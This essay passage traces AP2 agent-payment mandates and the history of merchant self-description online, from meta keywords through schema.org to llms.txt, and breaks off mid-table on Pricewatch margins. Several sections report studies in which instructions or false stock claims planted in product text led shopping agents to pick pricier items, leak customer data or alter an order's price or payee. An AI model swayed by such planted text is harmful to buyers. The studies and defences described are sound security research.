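The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds cryptographic signatures to purchases by agents and works alongside a shopping protocol such as UCP. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association for authentication standards, is developing standards for agent payments that draw on AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard.

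AP2's central idea is the mandate, a signed record of what the buyer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular order. A Payment Mandate shows the buyer's wallet and the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. If the buyer is present, a purchase of the $79 headphones with their $6.50 handling fee goes roughly like this, leaving out delivery and tax:

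1. The merchant's server returns an order for $85.50 and signs it.
2. Software computes a hash of the signed order, a short code that changes if anybody alters the order. Both mandates contain this code.
3. The buyer sees the order on a screen that no language model controls, and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The approval produces the signed mandates.
4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
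5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the order it signed, then takes the payment.

If someone raises the total to $110 after the buyer approves it, the hash no longer matches and the purchase should fail. Under UCP, the Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's whole signed order, so the signature on the agent's side also covers the merchant's signature, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. That would make it hard for the merchant to deny having made the offer.

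Buyers can also authorise a purchase in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The buyer signs "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" ones for a specific order. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows limits on which merchants and items the agent may choose, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows limits on the amount, the payee and the total budget. The merchant and the wallet check the order against these limits. If the merchant isn't sure what the buyer wants, it can require the buyer to come back and confirm.

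All this proves that the merchant offered a certain order and that the buyer approved it or set limits that allow it. It doesn't prove that the battery lasts 40 hours, or that the agent had good reasons for choosing those headphones. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the merchant's signature to protect the offer and on the buyer's limits to cap the loss if an agent picks a bad product. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that catalogue data and tool results shape a purchase before anyone signs it, and that the signatures don't cover them.

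### From planted instructions to planted facts

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, were the first to show how much this gap could matter, finding that merchants could corrupt a purchase without touching the signatures. They built an AP2 shopping system on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it ten times for outdoor basketball shoes. It gave sensible recommendations. They then put an instruction in one product's description, and that product came first in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted what the buyer had asked for, such as a preferred brand. The signed mandates remained valid. In a separate attack, a malicious user got the system to reveal another customer's data in two of ten runs. The study was small and covered only one shopping task.

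Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested the idea much more thoroughly in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, using a later version of AP2's sample software. They found that text written by merchants could change three parts of a purchase.

| What the text changed | Type of text | Success rate | Visible in the requests or signed order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | Instruction | 90% of 50 scenarios | Yes |
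| The contents, price or payee of the order | Instruction | 56% of 50 scenarios | Yes |
| Which displayed product the agent chose | Factual claim | 73.3% of 90 scenarios | No |

In the attacks on the agent's choice of product, the merchant added a single claim about stock or about one product having replaced another. The claim gave the agent an apparently good reason to recommend the more expensive of two products, but it contained no instruction and didn't contradict the buyer's request. The order then listed a real product at its displayed price, so every signature was valid and every AP2 check passed.

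The 73.3% comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Across seventeen Google models, the rate ranged from 23% to 73%, and more capable models weren't reliably safer, since a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 67%. The rate was 41% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. In tests of two unrelated agent systems, the claim worked in 30 of 30 trials with one and 29 of 30 with the other. The claim was responsible, because neither system ever chose the more expensive product without it.

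A model can learn to distrust instructions in a product description, because honest descriptions rarely contain any. Factual claims are harder to distrust, because descriptions exist to provide facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a planted instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%), but accepted a factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it matches the overall pattern.

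How the text reached the assistant also mattered. Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when Louck and colleagues pasted a false claim into the chat, but the more expensive one in all twelve trials when it fetched the same claim from a web page. The samples were small, and the test used a web page rather than a product feed. But a product record also reaches the agent from outside the conversation, so safeguards that examine only what the user types would miss a false claim there too.

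### Checking the order against the offer

Louck and colleagues built checks to catch these attacks. When the agent shows products to the buyer, the software saves each product's identifier, price and currency. Before payment, it compares the order with that saved copy. Each line of the order must match a product the buyer saw, at the price shown, and the lines must add up to the total. The money must also go to the merchant that displayed the product. The checks caught every kind of tampering they tested, with no false alarms.

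Ordinary software does the comparison, so persuasive wording can't change the result. The comparison would catch a protection plan that the merchant added only at checkout, but not an overpriced plan shown from the start.

AP2's own limits also help when someone sets them. In tests with 27 models, a list of permitted payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a ceiling at the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling let through all 597 orders with an unwanted extra, because the total hadn't changed. Binding catches those orders because the extra item was never displayed. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the buyer present left the limits empty, so a developer who copied it would start without them.

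Checks like these work whichever model a shopper uses, although the attacks they stop succeed more often with some models than others. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) describes a separate group of flaws in the platforms, such as taking the payment address from an untrusted source. Those flaws put users at risk whatever model the agent runs on, so they have to be fixed in the protocol.

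Binding did not protect against false claims. Louck and colleagues ran it on 68 orders in which a claim had led the agent to choose the more expensive product, and it accepted all 68. This was the correct result for this kind of check, because each order matched the offer exactly.

### Asking the buyer

For those cases, the researchers added a confirmation step. The software finds the cheapest displayed product that meets the buyer's stated requirements and asks the buyer to approve any extra spending. It flagged all 68 orders, which was inevitable because each attack aimed to sell a more expensive product. It also interrupted honest purchases. Of 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, the software asked for confirmation on all 16 that gave no budget and on none of the 8 that gave one.

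This improves on an ordinary payment screen because a prompt such as "this costs $50 more than another match" gives the buyer a reason to look at what the agent rejected.

However, the prompt shows the extra cost but not the false claim behind it. If the buyer asks why the agent chose the more expensive pair, the agent will presumably repeat that the cheaper one is no longer available. The buyer may then approve the purchase because of the same false claim.

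The confirmation rule also seems to protect buyers less when they state a loose budget, although Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes needless prompts without weakening the protection. If a buyer allows up to $150 and a false claim moves the agent from a $79 pair of headphones to a $129 pair, the purchase is within budget and the rule, as they describe it, doesn't trigger a prompt. A false claim can also lead the agent to choose the cheapest product, for example by doubling its stated battery life. The buyer then gets the wrong headphones with no extra spending to flag.

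### Why a plausible false fact gets through

Filters that read the merchant's text do poorly at this too. A scanner that Louck and colleagues used as a secondary defence wrongly blocked 12% of honest cases in a varied test set, and it missed 79% of the order-changing instructions when AI had paraphrased them. A false claim about stock offers even less to detect, because it contains no instruction. People miss subtle steering as well. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers blocked harmless-looking text designed to influence an agent's choice of add-on in only 2.9% of judgments, compared with 91.4% for open instructions.

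A service can delete praise without harming the buyer, but it can't delete every statement that a product is out of stock, because many are true and an agent that never saw them would keep recommending unavailable products. Turning the statement into a field doesn't solve this, since a merchant who wants to sell the more expensive headphones could mark the cheaper pair `out_of_stock`, and the record would look the same as an honest one. Louck and colleagues planted their claims in free text, so it is unknown whether a false field value would mislead agents more or less often. Agents responded more strongly to badges and ratings in ACES's structured records, which suggests that false field values might mislead them more often.

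Binding has a similar weakness. It compares the merchant's order with the merchant's own listing, so it can detect a contradiction between them but not a lie that appears in both. Signatures make it easier to prove that the two match but add no evidence about the product.

Claude Opus 5 did better by treating the claim as something to verify. In its replies, it declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, proposed a third product or checked availability with the merchant. Asking the merchant works only if the merchant answers honestly the second time. Evidence from another source, such as the manufacturer's product list or another shop with the cheaper pair in stock, would be more reliable. An agent can look for this evidence quickly, but it would have to check claims that seem ordinary, most of which will be true.

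Good records could at least help a buyer complain afterwards. AP2's mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, but the shopping protocol determines what the signed order contains, and a claim from a catalogue description may not appear there. The copy that Louck and colleagues save for their order check contains only identifiers, prices and currencies. Also saving a merchant-signed copy of the description wouldn't have changed any of the 68 choices, but it would preserve the false claim if the merchant later edited the listing.

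## Websites describing themselves to machines, from keyword tags to llms.txt

Programs have relied on websites' descriptions of themselves since the mid-1990s, long before AI agents could shop. For most of that time the programs were search engines, and a site could attract visitors by describing itself well or by lying. Several formats have depended on sites being honest. Most search engines stopped using keyword tags within a few years, while about half of all web pages now use other formats. The newest format is llms.txt, and most llms.txt files are never read.

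### Keywords that visitors never saw

A web page can contain text that browsers don't display. In the 1990s, site owners could list words describing a page in its keywords meta tag, and some search engines treated those words as part of the page's text. A headphone shop's tag might look like this:

```
<meta name="keywords" content="headphones, wireless, over-ear, audio">
```

The search engines Infoseek and AltaVista read the keywords meta tag by early 1996, according to Danny Sullivan's 2002 ClickZ article *Death of a Meta Tag*. By mid-1997, four of the seven major search engines did. Some site owners filled the tag with misleading words or repeated the same word over and over. Lycos stopped reading it in 1998 and AltaVista in July 2002. AltaVista's director of search said that repetition and spam had made the tag an unreliable guide to a site's content.

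Google (2009) confirmed that its web search ignores the keywords meta tag when ranking pages. It gives the example of Bob, who copies the keywords from his rival Alice's tag into his own and adds her company's name, AliceCo. If a search engine trusted the tag, people looking for AliceCo might find Bob's site instead. Google blamed the abuse partly on the tag being invisible to visitors. Repeating "AliceCo" throughout the visible text would put off Bob's own customers.

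Google still used such tags in its Search Appliance, a product companies bought to run their own searches. Employees gain little by mislabelling documents for their colleagues, so the tags could be useful inside a company even though they had failed on the open web.

Google sometimes displays another tag, the page's description, under a search result but doesn't use it for ranking, so a site can promote itself there without ranking higher. OpenAI is less cautious with its product feed, where the information sellers enter can improve their ranking.

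Some search engines kept the keywords tag after spam led others to drop it. Inktomi gave it little weight and planned to keep it for as long as it improved results. Yahoo, which continued to support the tag after Inktomi, had stopped by October 2009, according to Search Engine Watch's *This breaking news just in the meta keywords tag is still dead* (2009). Giving a field little weight reduces the incentive to fake it but also makes honest entries less useful.

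Google tried the idea again in 2012 with a keywords tag for news publishers. Search Engine Land recounts that Google had dropped that tag too by 2018. Google didn't announce the change, so the tag may have failed because of abuse or just because it added little.

### The semantic web and its critics

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), published in *Scientific American* in May 2001, made a far more ambitious proposal that websites publish facts in a form software agents could combine and reason about. Its first author, Tim Berners-Lee, had invented the web. In the article's opening story, Lucy asks her agent to find a physiotherapist for her mother. The agent looks for clinics within 20 miles that her mother's insurance covers and that trusted services rate as excellent or very good, then matches their free appointments to the family's calendars.

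Agents of that period couldn't interpret ordinary prose, so the web pages had to supply the meaning. Each fact would be a triple, roughly a subject, a verb and an object:

```
(headphones HP-204)   (has price)       (79 US dollars)
(headphones HP-204)   (has seller)      (Example Audio)
(Example Audio)       (has zip code)    (14850)
```

Every part of a triple could have its own identifier on the web, so that a program wouldn't confuse a billing address with a delivery address. Documents called ontologies would define the terms and the relations between them. If one shop wrote "zip code" and another "postal code", an ontology could state that they meant the same thing. Berners-Lee and colleagues expected online catalogues to be an early use that would benefit both buyers and sellers.

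The proposal allowed for dishonesty. Agents were to be "skeptical of assertions" until they had checked the source, and digital signatures would show who had made each statement. An agent could also ask a service to prove an answer by listing the facts and rules behind it. But a proof that starts from false claims can reach a false answer, and signing a statement doesn't make it true, as with AP2's signed orders. Lucy's agent was safe mainly because it already knew which rating services to trust, whereas a buyer's agent dealing with an unfamiliar shop has no such list.

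The writer Cory Doctorow drafted an attack on this kind of thinking in the same month and published it in August. Doctorow (2001), in *Metacrap*, imagines washing machine suppliers agreeing on a common vocabulary for size, capacity, energy use, water use and price, so that a buyer could search all their stocks at once. He gives seven reasons why reliable descriptions of this kind would never exist:

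- People lie when lying pays.
- People are too lazy to fill in the fields.
- People make careless mistakes even when accuracy would earn them money.
- People are poor judges of themselves.
- No vocabulary is neutral between competitors.
- Any standard measure favours whatever scores well on it.
- There is more than one reasonable way to describe a thing.

Doctorow still thought metadata useful if readers didn't trust it too much. He preferred information that a program gathers by observation, such as Google's counts of links to a page, to descriptions that people write to be found. A shopping service has similar information, such as its own record of how often customers return a product, which is more reliable than the self-reported return rate that OpenAI's feed once accepted.

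### Markup that search engines reward

Semantic web researchers built the standards, but for years websites used them mainly for narrow purposes such as news feeds and contact details. GoodRelations, a vocabulary for describing goods on sale, belonged to the semantic web tradition. According to *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* (2015), by Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, who worked at Google and Microsoft, each successful format had one widely used application that read it, and a vocabulary for the whole web needed an application with equally broad coverage. That application turned out to be web search.

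Yahoo and then Google began adding structured data from a page to its search result, such as a recipe's details or an event's date. A few hundred thousand sites marked up their pages to get these fuller listings, now called rich results. But each topic had its own vocabulary and the search engines recommended different ones, so most site owners added nothing. In 2011, Bing, Google and Yahoo launched a single vocabulary called schema.org, and Yandex joined later. It took in GoodRelations for product data. A shop selling the headphones from the earlier example could include this in its page:

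```
{ "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Wireless over-ear headphones, black",
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": "79.00",
    "priceCurrency": "USD",
    "availability": "InStock" },
  "aggregateRating": {
    "@type": "AggregateRating",
    "ratingValue": "4.8",
    "reviewCount": "2310" } }
```

In schema.org markup, the price belongs to the offer, not the product, because other shops may sell the same product for less. A search engine that reads the markup can show the price, stock status and star rating beneath the link. Meusel, Bizer and Paulheim (2015), in *A Web-scale Study of the Adoption and Evolution of the schema.org Vocabulary*, consider this more prominent display the main reason sites add markup. It gives shops a reason to publish their ratings, but it also tempts dishonest shops to invent better ones.

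Websites adopted structured data rapidly. Web Data Commons, a project that extracts markup from a large public crawl of the web, found some kind of structured data on 5.7% of pages in 2010. The share had reached 47.4% by 2021 (Primpeli, 2022) and 51.25% in the October 2024 crawl (Brinkmann, 2025). The number of sites with product markup rose from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million in 2024.

Sites mostly adopted the parts of schema.org's vocabulary that some program displayed. Meusel and colleagues looked for 233 classes, or kinds of thing, that schema.org had added early on, and found no trace of 113 of them by 2014. Some of the missing classes were for nerves and veins. Others were for actions intended for email, which a web crawl couldn't have captured, so the number of unused classes was probably lower.

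Newer figures from Google's own crawling, which Google and the schema.org community began publishing in June 2026, show the same pattern (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reports that products, reviews and average ratings each appear on between 1 and 10 million domains, while half of the 958 types appear on fewer than 1,000. The types for return policies and shipping details, which Google asks for in its enhanced shopping listings, appear on 100,000 to 1 million domains. A search engine can evidently get many shops to publish their return terms by offering a better listing in exchange, whereas OpenAI's feed leaves those terms optional.

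### What became of Doctorow's objections

Laziness proved much less of an obstacle than Doctorow expected, because publishing systems such as WordPress and Drupal can generate markup from information a site already stores. The shop's owner may never see the markup. This automation is also why some of the most common markup types describe parts of a page, such as its navigation links, rather than anything a shopper would care about.

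Doctorow was right that people make careless mistakes even at their own expense. He searched eBay for "plam" and found nine Palm Pilot listings with that misspelling, which most buyers would never find. Meusel and Paulheim (2015), in *Heuristics for Fixing Common Errors in Deployed schema.org Microdata*, found similar mistakes across 398,542 sites that used schema.org in 2013.

| Mistake | Example | Share of sites |
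|---|---|---|
| Plain text in place of a linked record | A manufacturer's name with no record for the company | 56.6% of sites using such fields |
| A value that software can't read | "10 votes" where only a number belongs | 9.6% of sites using such fields |
| A type that doesn't exist | `localbusiness` instead of `LocalBusiness` | 6.1% |
| A field on the wrong kind of record | A price attached to the product instead of the offer | 4.0% |
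| A field that doesn't exist | `currency` instead of `priceCurrency` | 3.9% |
| A wrong address for the vocabulary | `SChema.org` | 1.2% |

Many of these errors are easy to repair. Meusel and Paulheim wrote rules that correct common mistakes after a program has collected the data, and schema.org's designers had deliberately left most of the hard work to the programs reading the markup. Tests by Steiner and colleagues suggested that language models can handle even more variety.

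Sites using schema.org also made some mistakes less often than publishers of Linked Open Data, a collection of datasets that follow the original semantic web standards more closely. About 6% of schema.org documents used an undefined type and 10% used an undefined field, compared with 39% and 72% in an earlier study of linked data. But schema.org documents used plain text instead of a linked record three times as often. The search engines' rewards may explain only part of the difference, because the samples came from different crawls and schema.org is simpler to use.

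The objection that people misjudge themselves applies less to prices and stock, which shops can take straight from a database. It matters more for a claim such as "up to 40 hours on one charge", which a manufacturer may believe after testing the product in ideal conditions.

Doctorow expected rival suppliers to argue endlessly over what a vocabulary should emphasise. A maker of efficient washing machines would list energy use first, while a maker of flashy ones would start with colour. Search engines avoided most of this by defining the vocabulary themselves. Google chooses which types can appear as rich results and which fields they require. The resulting vocabulary is shared but not neutral, because shoppers see the qualities that Google decided to display.

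Descriptions also became more uniform between 2012 and 2014 in 56 of the 57 classes that Meusel and colleagues found in wide use. People may still reasonably describe the same headphones differently, but they increasingly fill in the same fields. Shared software and Google's published examples probably explain much of this change.

Sites changed what they published to improve how Google listed them, and they could do this without stating anything false. Once Google displayed review stars, businesses could put ratings of themselves on their own home pages and often get stars in search results. Google also displayed answers from pages marked as lists of frequently asked questions, and millions of sites adopted that markup in the hope of a larger listing.

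Doctorow's first objection was that people lie, and Web Data Commons can't measure that. Its tests catch a review count of "10 votes" because the value contains a word, but a count of 2,310 would pass even if the reviews were invented.

### How Google policed false markup

Google's early rules for markup addressed the main weakness of the keywords tag. Google (2012) said that markup was more likely to earn a rich result if it was accurate, up to date and matched content that visitors could see. Its software would probably ignore misleading markup, and its staff could switch off rich results for a whole site.

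A program can check part of this. If the headphones cost $59 in the markup and $79 on the page, a crawler can detect the mismatch without any information about headphones. The rule also makes it hard for a shop to deceive Google without showing the same lie to its customers, some of whom might notice. But a shop that puts a fake 4.8 rating in both places passes the test. The order checks that Louck and colleagues built for AP2 had the same gap.

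In February 2014, Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Sends Manual Actions For Rich Snippet Spam & Spammy Structured Markup* the first notice it had seen of a Google penalty for false markup. The notice listed markup for invisible content and for irrelevant or misleading content among the possible offences. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Latest Manual Action Penalty*, Google had recently raised the standard a site had to meet for rich results, which cut their number by 15%.

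The punishment was fairly mild. A penalised site loses its rich results but keeps its position in the rankings, according to notes on Google's question-and-answer sessions in Lumar's *Structured Data & Schema*. A shop with no real reviews might therefore risk little by inventing some, since the penalty would only remove stars it hadn't earned. A shop that also relies on showing honest price and stock information in its listings risks more, because it could lose that too.

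In 2017, Search Engine Roundtable reported that spam still got through because it wasn't always easy to detect. John Mueller of Google gave the example of sites using the wrong markup for a type of page, which some did by mistake and others on purpose. A system that penalizes every mismatch will therefore penalize some shops for honest mistakes.

In September 2019, Google stopped trying to judge ratings from reviews controlled by the business being reviewed. *Making review rich results more helpful* (2019) announced that Google would no longer display stars for a business or organisation based on such reviews, even if they came from another company's widget, because the business had chosen to embed it. Sites that collect reviews of other businesses could still show stars. Google didn't penalise anyone for leaving the old markup in place.

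The change removed the reward without Google having to identify the false reviews, but it also took stars away from honest businesses. Within days, roughly one starred result in ten had lost its stars. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data Shows A 4-5 Point Drop In Review Rich Results In Google* (2019) reported that the share of search results with review stars fell from 39.2% to 35.8% by one company's measure and from 42.5% to 37.3% by another's.

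However, the rule covered ratings of businesses, not of the products they sell, so our imaginary shop could still get stars for the headphones. The seller has much the same interest in both ratings. Google may have judged that product reviews on shop pages were too useful to lose, even though sellers control many of them.

### A guide for language models

The newest format for describing a site to machines makes no attempt at checking. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI organisations Answer.AI and fast.ai, proposed llms.txt in September 2024. It is a text file, usually at the top level of a website, that gives a language model a short guide to the site so that it doesn't have to work through every page. The file uses Markdown, with a title, a summary and lists of links with notes. The headphone shop's file might look like this:

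```
# Example Audio

> Online shop for headphones and speakers.

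## Products
- [Wireless over-ear headphones](/hp-204): $79, up to 40 hours on one charge

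## Policies
- [Returns](/returns): 30 days for unused goods

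## Optional
- [Our story](/about): How the shop began
```

A model can skip the "Optional" section of llms.txt if it has limited room. The site's owner chooses the links and writes the notes, and the format provides no way to verify either. People sometimes confuse the file with robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers shouldn't visit, but llms.txt doesn't permit or forbid anything.

Google gave site owners contradictory advice about llms.txt in late May 2026. Its guide to AI search features described such files as unnecessary for appearing in AI search. Days later, the team behind its Chrome browser added an llms.txt check to Lighthouse, a tool that tests websites. Google's John Mueller explained that the file wasn't for search and called it a "temporary crutch" that might help AI coding tools read technical documentation.

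*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined 137,210 domains that use analytics software from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. About 38,000 of them, or 28%, published an llms.txt file. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests.

The remaining 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests between them, mostly from software with no connection to shopping.

| Source of the request | Share of requests |
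|---|---|
| Tools that audit websites, profile their technology or study llms.txt | 45% |
| Unidentified programs | 15% |
| General web crawlers, such as Google's | 13% |
| AI agents and services built for them | 10.5% |
| Crawlers collecting training data for AI models | 5% |
| AI assistants and AI search services | 4% |
| People | 4% |
| Link previews in chat and social apps | 3% |

Among named AI tools, OpenAI's training crawler requested llms.txt files most often, followed by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The link-preview program of the chat app Slack fetched the files more often than the crawler for the AI search engine Perplexity did. No AI program requested the file from a site that didn't have one, so agents apparently fetch it only when a link, an index or a user directs them to it.

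Linehan didn't test whether the coding agents were mostly reading technical documentation, so Mueller's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A request also doesn't show that a program acted on what it received. The 28% figure is probably too high for the web as a whole, because Ahrefs customers pay more attention to search marketing than most site owners do. In a large random sample of sites that Common Crawl could reach, about 12% of requests for the file returned text.

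### What the files contain

Common Crawl, whose public archive Web Data Commons uses, examined the contents of 584,107 files for *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). About 68% of the files came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone produced 41%. Nearly half of the files mention MCP, almost always because Wix inserts a line pointing agents to a service they can call. For many small businesses, then, the file mainly directs agents to an API instead of web pages.

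Half of the files had the full structure of title, summary and lists of links. Only a third had the explanatory notes on links that were supposed to make the format useful, and 23% had no links at all. Some contained the placeholder "[Insert company name]" from a chatbot's draft. Doctorow's complaint about laziness is more accurate here than it was for schema.org, perhaps because no search engine rewarded sites for completing the file.

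Common Crawl searched llms.txt files for phrases meant to influence the model reading them. It found mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files, or 0.6%. Most of these are probably harmless, because the format is meant to direct models to useful pages. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product or never mention its competitors. Ten matched the pattern of a serious prompt injection, but only four were real. These were a security researcher's labelled trap, a joke about crawler logs, an instruction to act as a catgirl, and an instruction to bark like a dog and fetch another file.

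These numbers are lower bounds, as Common Crawl acknowledges, because a search for known phrases misses anything worded differently. It would also miss plausible false claims like those Louck and colleagues planted, such as "The HP-204 has replaced the HP-200", which contains no suspicious words.

Plain advertising was also much more common than the count of 102 suggests. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, had placed nearly 15,000 of the files on unused domains to tell language models that the domains were for sale. Each file contained a title and a summary but no links.

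An llms.txt file can mislead without anyone intending it. Thirty-two llms.txt files stated that Common Crawl's crawler wasn't welcome. Common Crawl checked the robots.txt files, which actually control access, and none of the 31 sites it could check blocked the crawler. One site, proform.com, wrongly described its robots.txt as blocking the crawler. The description had probably been wrong or out of date for some time, and with so few readers there was little chance of anyone noticing. A shop's llms.txt file could keep an outdated price or returns policy in the same way.

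The low rate of manipulation is therefore weak evidence that site owners are honest with AI systems. Most of them use a file generated from a template, and a seller has little reason to lie in a file that almost nobody reads. Researchers are already interested in the possibility of manipulation. The most active research crawler in Linehan's logs identified itself as a survey of prompt injection.

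### Why some markup lasts

This history suggests that markup remains useful when the systems that read it both reward sites for publishing it and check what they publish. Sites publish markup because they get a reward or hope for one, and checking affects whether those systems can keep relying on it. Sites could gain from using the keywords tag, but there was little checking, and spam soon overwhelmed it. The reward for product markup was larger and the markup was partly checked, and search engines still use it fifteen years after schema.org began.

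PPC Land notes that Google has scaled back its display of frequently asked questions, but the markup for them is still on more than a million domains. Removing it takes effort, and sites lose nothing by leaving it in place. llms.txt spread to thousands of sites before any major AI company had promised to read it. The number of sites using a format is therefore a poor measure of whether agents should trust it, or even of whether anyone reads it.

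A reward for markup also works only on sites that have something to declare. Most sites don't check facts and won't start doing so to get a better listing. Fact-check markup can earn a label in Google News, but after years of availability it appears on only 1,000 to 10,000 domains.

Product markup may also have succeeded because it saved search engines work. According to Guha and colleagues, programs that extracted prices from ordinary pages broke whenever a site changed its layout. Putting the price in a named field solved this, whereas the keywords tag mostly repeated words that a search engine could find in the page. Product markup might therefore have lasted even with weaker policing, and we can't separate the effects of policing and saved work from the history alone.

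This second advantage is shrinking for AI agents. A language model can usually find the price on an unfamiliar page, and the agents that Steiner and colleagues tested did best with plain extracted text. An AI service can therefore more easily ignore untrusted markup than a search engine could in 2011. It can also compare the markup with the page.

That comparison depends on the shop still having a page for people. When a merchant serves agents through an API, the buyer sees the price at checkout but may never see the rating or description that led the agent to the product. Those fields can become as hidden from customers as the old keywords tag, unless the AI service shows them to the buyer or checks them against the public page.

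## Price-comparison sites and airline reservation systems

People were choosing from structured listings long before AI agents could. Travel agents booked flights from computer records in the 1980s, and by 2000 shoppers were buying computer parts from lists sorted by price. Sellers had years to adapt and a financial incentive to do so, and economists and regulators recorded what they did.

### Why competition can leave part of the price hidden

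A list sorted by one field forces sellers to compete on that field, because those near the bottom get few customers. Sellers can recover the profit they lose through anything the list leaves out, such as delivery charges, return terms or product quality. Economists call it obfuscation when sellers make offers harder to compare or make comparison less damaging to themselves.

An honest rival that exposes hidden charges may not win the customers. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, using the example of a hotel. A room costs the hotel $100 to provide. Each guest also spends $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing, and doesn't think about them when booking. Competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80.

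An honest hotel charges $100 with free extras and warns travellers about its rival. Those who listen learn to avoid the rival's paid extras, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of paying to park, at a cost of $10 in money and trouble. The rival now costs them $90 in all, so they stay there. The warning helps the rival's guests but brings the honest hotel no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

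But the $80 price relies on other guests paying for the extras. If the hotel still needs $100 per room on average, its price depends on how many of them do:

```
room price  =  100 − 20 × share of guests who buy the extras
```

| Guests who avoid the extras | Room price | Total cost to a guest who avoids them | Total cost to a guest who buys them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $80 | $90 | $100 |
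| 25% | $85 | $95 | $105 |
| 50% | $90 | $100 | $110 |
| 75% | $95 | $105 | $115 |

If more than half of the guests avoided the extras, those guests would do better at the honest hotel. Shopping agents that read the terms could push a market past that point. Until then, buyers with careful agents would get a discount funded by higher bills for everyone else.

This argument applies only to extras that a buyer can avoid. A buyer who learns of a compulsory $6.50 handling fee would still have to pay it, so there is no bargain to exploit, and an honest shop can compete for that buyer.

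### Computer parts on Pricewatch

Pricewatch was a search engine for computer parts. A shopper picked a category, such as 128 MB memory modules of a certain speed, and saw retailers listed from cheapest to most expensive, twelve to a page. Most were small firms that hardly advertised and depended on the site for customers. Retailers entered their own prices in its database, much as merchants now send feeds to an AI service.

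Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, recorded the lowest prices in four memory categories every hour from May 2000 to May 2001. They also obtained sales and cost records from a firm that ran two of the shops. Both shops sold a low-, a medium- and a high-quality module in every category, and the price of the low-quality one determined a shop's place on the list.

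Demand for the low-quality modules was extremely sensitive to price. The estimated elasticities ranged from −17 to −33, which means that a 1% price rise reduced a shop's sales by very roughly 17–33%. Most of this effect came from losing position on the list. For the slower 128 MB modules, falling from first place to seventh cut a shop's sales of the low-quality module by 83%. It also cut sales of the medium-quality module by 66% and the high-quality one by 51%, even though their prices had not changed.

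The better modules lost sales because many shoppers used the list to choose a shop and then compared products there. The firm's two shops sold identical products, but people who bought the better modules tended to choose the shop that ranked higher for a module they weren't buying. A shopper who knew all the prices would have had no reason to care about that ranking.

A cheap, low-quality module therefore worked as an advertisement. When customers tried to order such a module, one retailer sent them to a page with several upgrades already selected, which they had to find and deselect. It charged $15.91 extra for three-day delivery, which cost it about $4 more, and $30.96 extra for two-day, which cost it about $6 more. Some retailers gave no warranty on their cheapest goods and kept 20% of the price if a customer returned anything.

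Competing on price also made the products worse. Processors at the top of Pricewatch's lists came without a fan. An experienced installer can attach one in under a minute, but a beginner might ruin a $200 chip trying. Better memory modules sometimes cost retailers only a dollar or two more, but a shop that listed a decent module on fair terms would have appeared behind dozens of cheaper offers. The firm that supplied the data sometimes sent the better module to customers who had ordered the worse one, without telling them, because handling returns of the worse module cost more than the firm saved by shipping it.

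### How Pricewatch changed its rules

Pricewatch twice changed how it handled shipping charges, and retailers adapted each time.

| Pricewatch's rule | What retailers did |
|---|---|
| Sort by item price alone | Some listed a module at $1 and added $40 for shipping at checkout |
| Cap ground shipping at $11 and show the charge in its own column | Many charged exactly $11, and some left the column blank or gave a range. One warned that such orders had low priority and might take two weeks |
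| Require the shipping charge and sort by the total | Ground shipping became comparable, but buyers who wanted faster delivery still had to check each shop |

The last change seems to have worked for the charge it covered. This required both a rule that made the field compulsory and a ranking that used it, since displaying the charge beside the price had not been enough.

Some retailers also made it hard to find the advertised price on their own sites, or honoured it only by telephone, where staff could presumably try to sell the caller something more expensive. Pricewatch responded with a "buy now" button that was supposed to lead straight to the advertised product.

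Software that collected prices from shops' pages did even worse. In 2001, Ellison and Ellison searched for a common memory module on Yahoo Shopping, which gathered prices from shops that Yahoo itself hosted. The five cheapest results came from merchants who had found out how to make the software read their price as zero. Their real prices were 50–100% higher than those on Pricewatch. The next hundred or so results also had misread prices or were products in the wrong category. A language model would read those pages much better.

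### What buyers gained from the list

The next table shows how much of each sale price the firm kept after paying for the module, shipping, labour, card fees and fraud.

| Margin | 128 MB, slower | 128 MB, faster | 256 MB, slower | 256 MB, faster |
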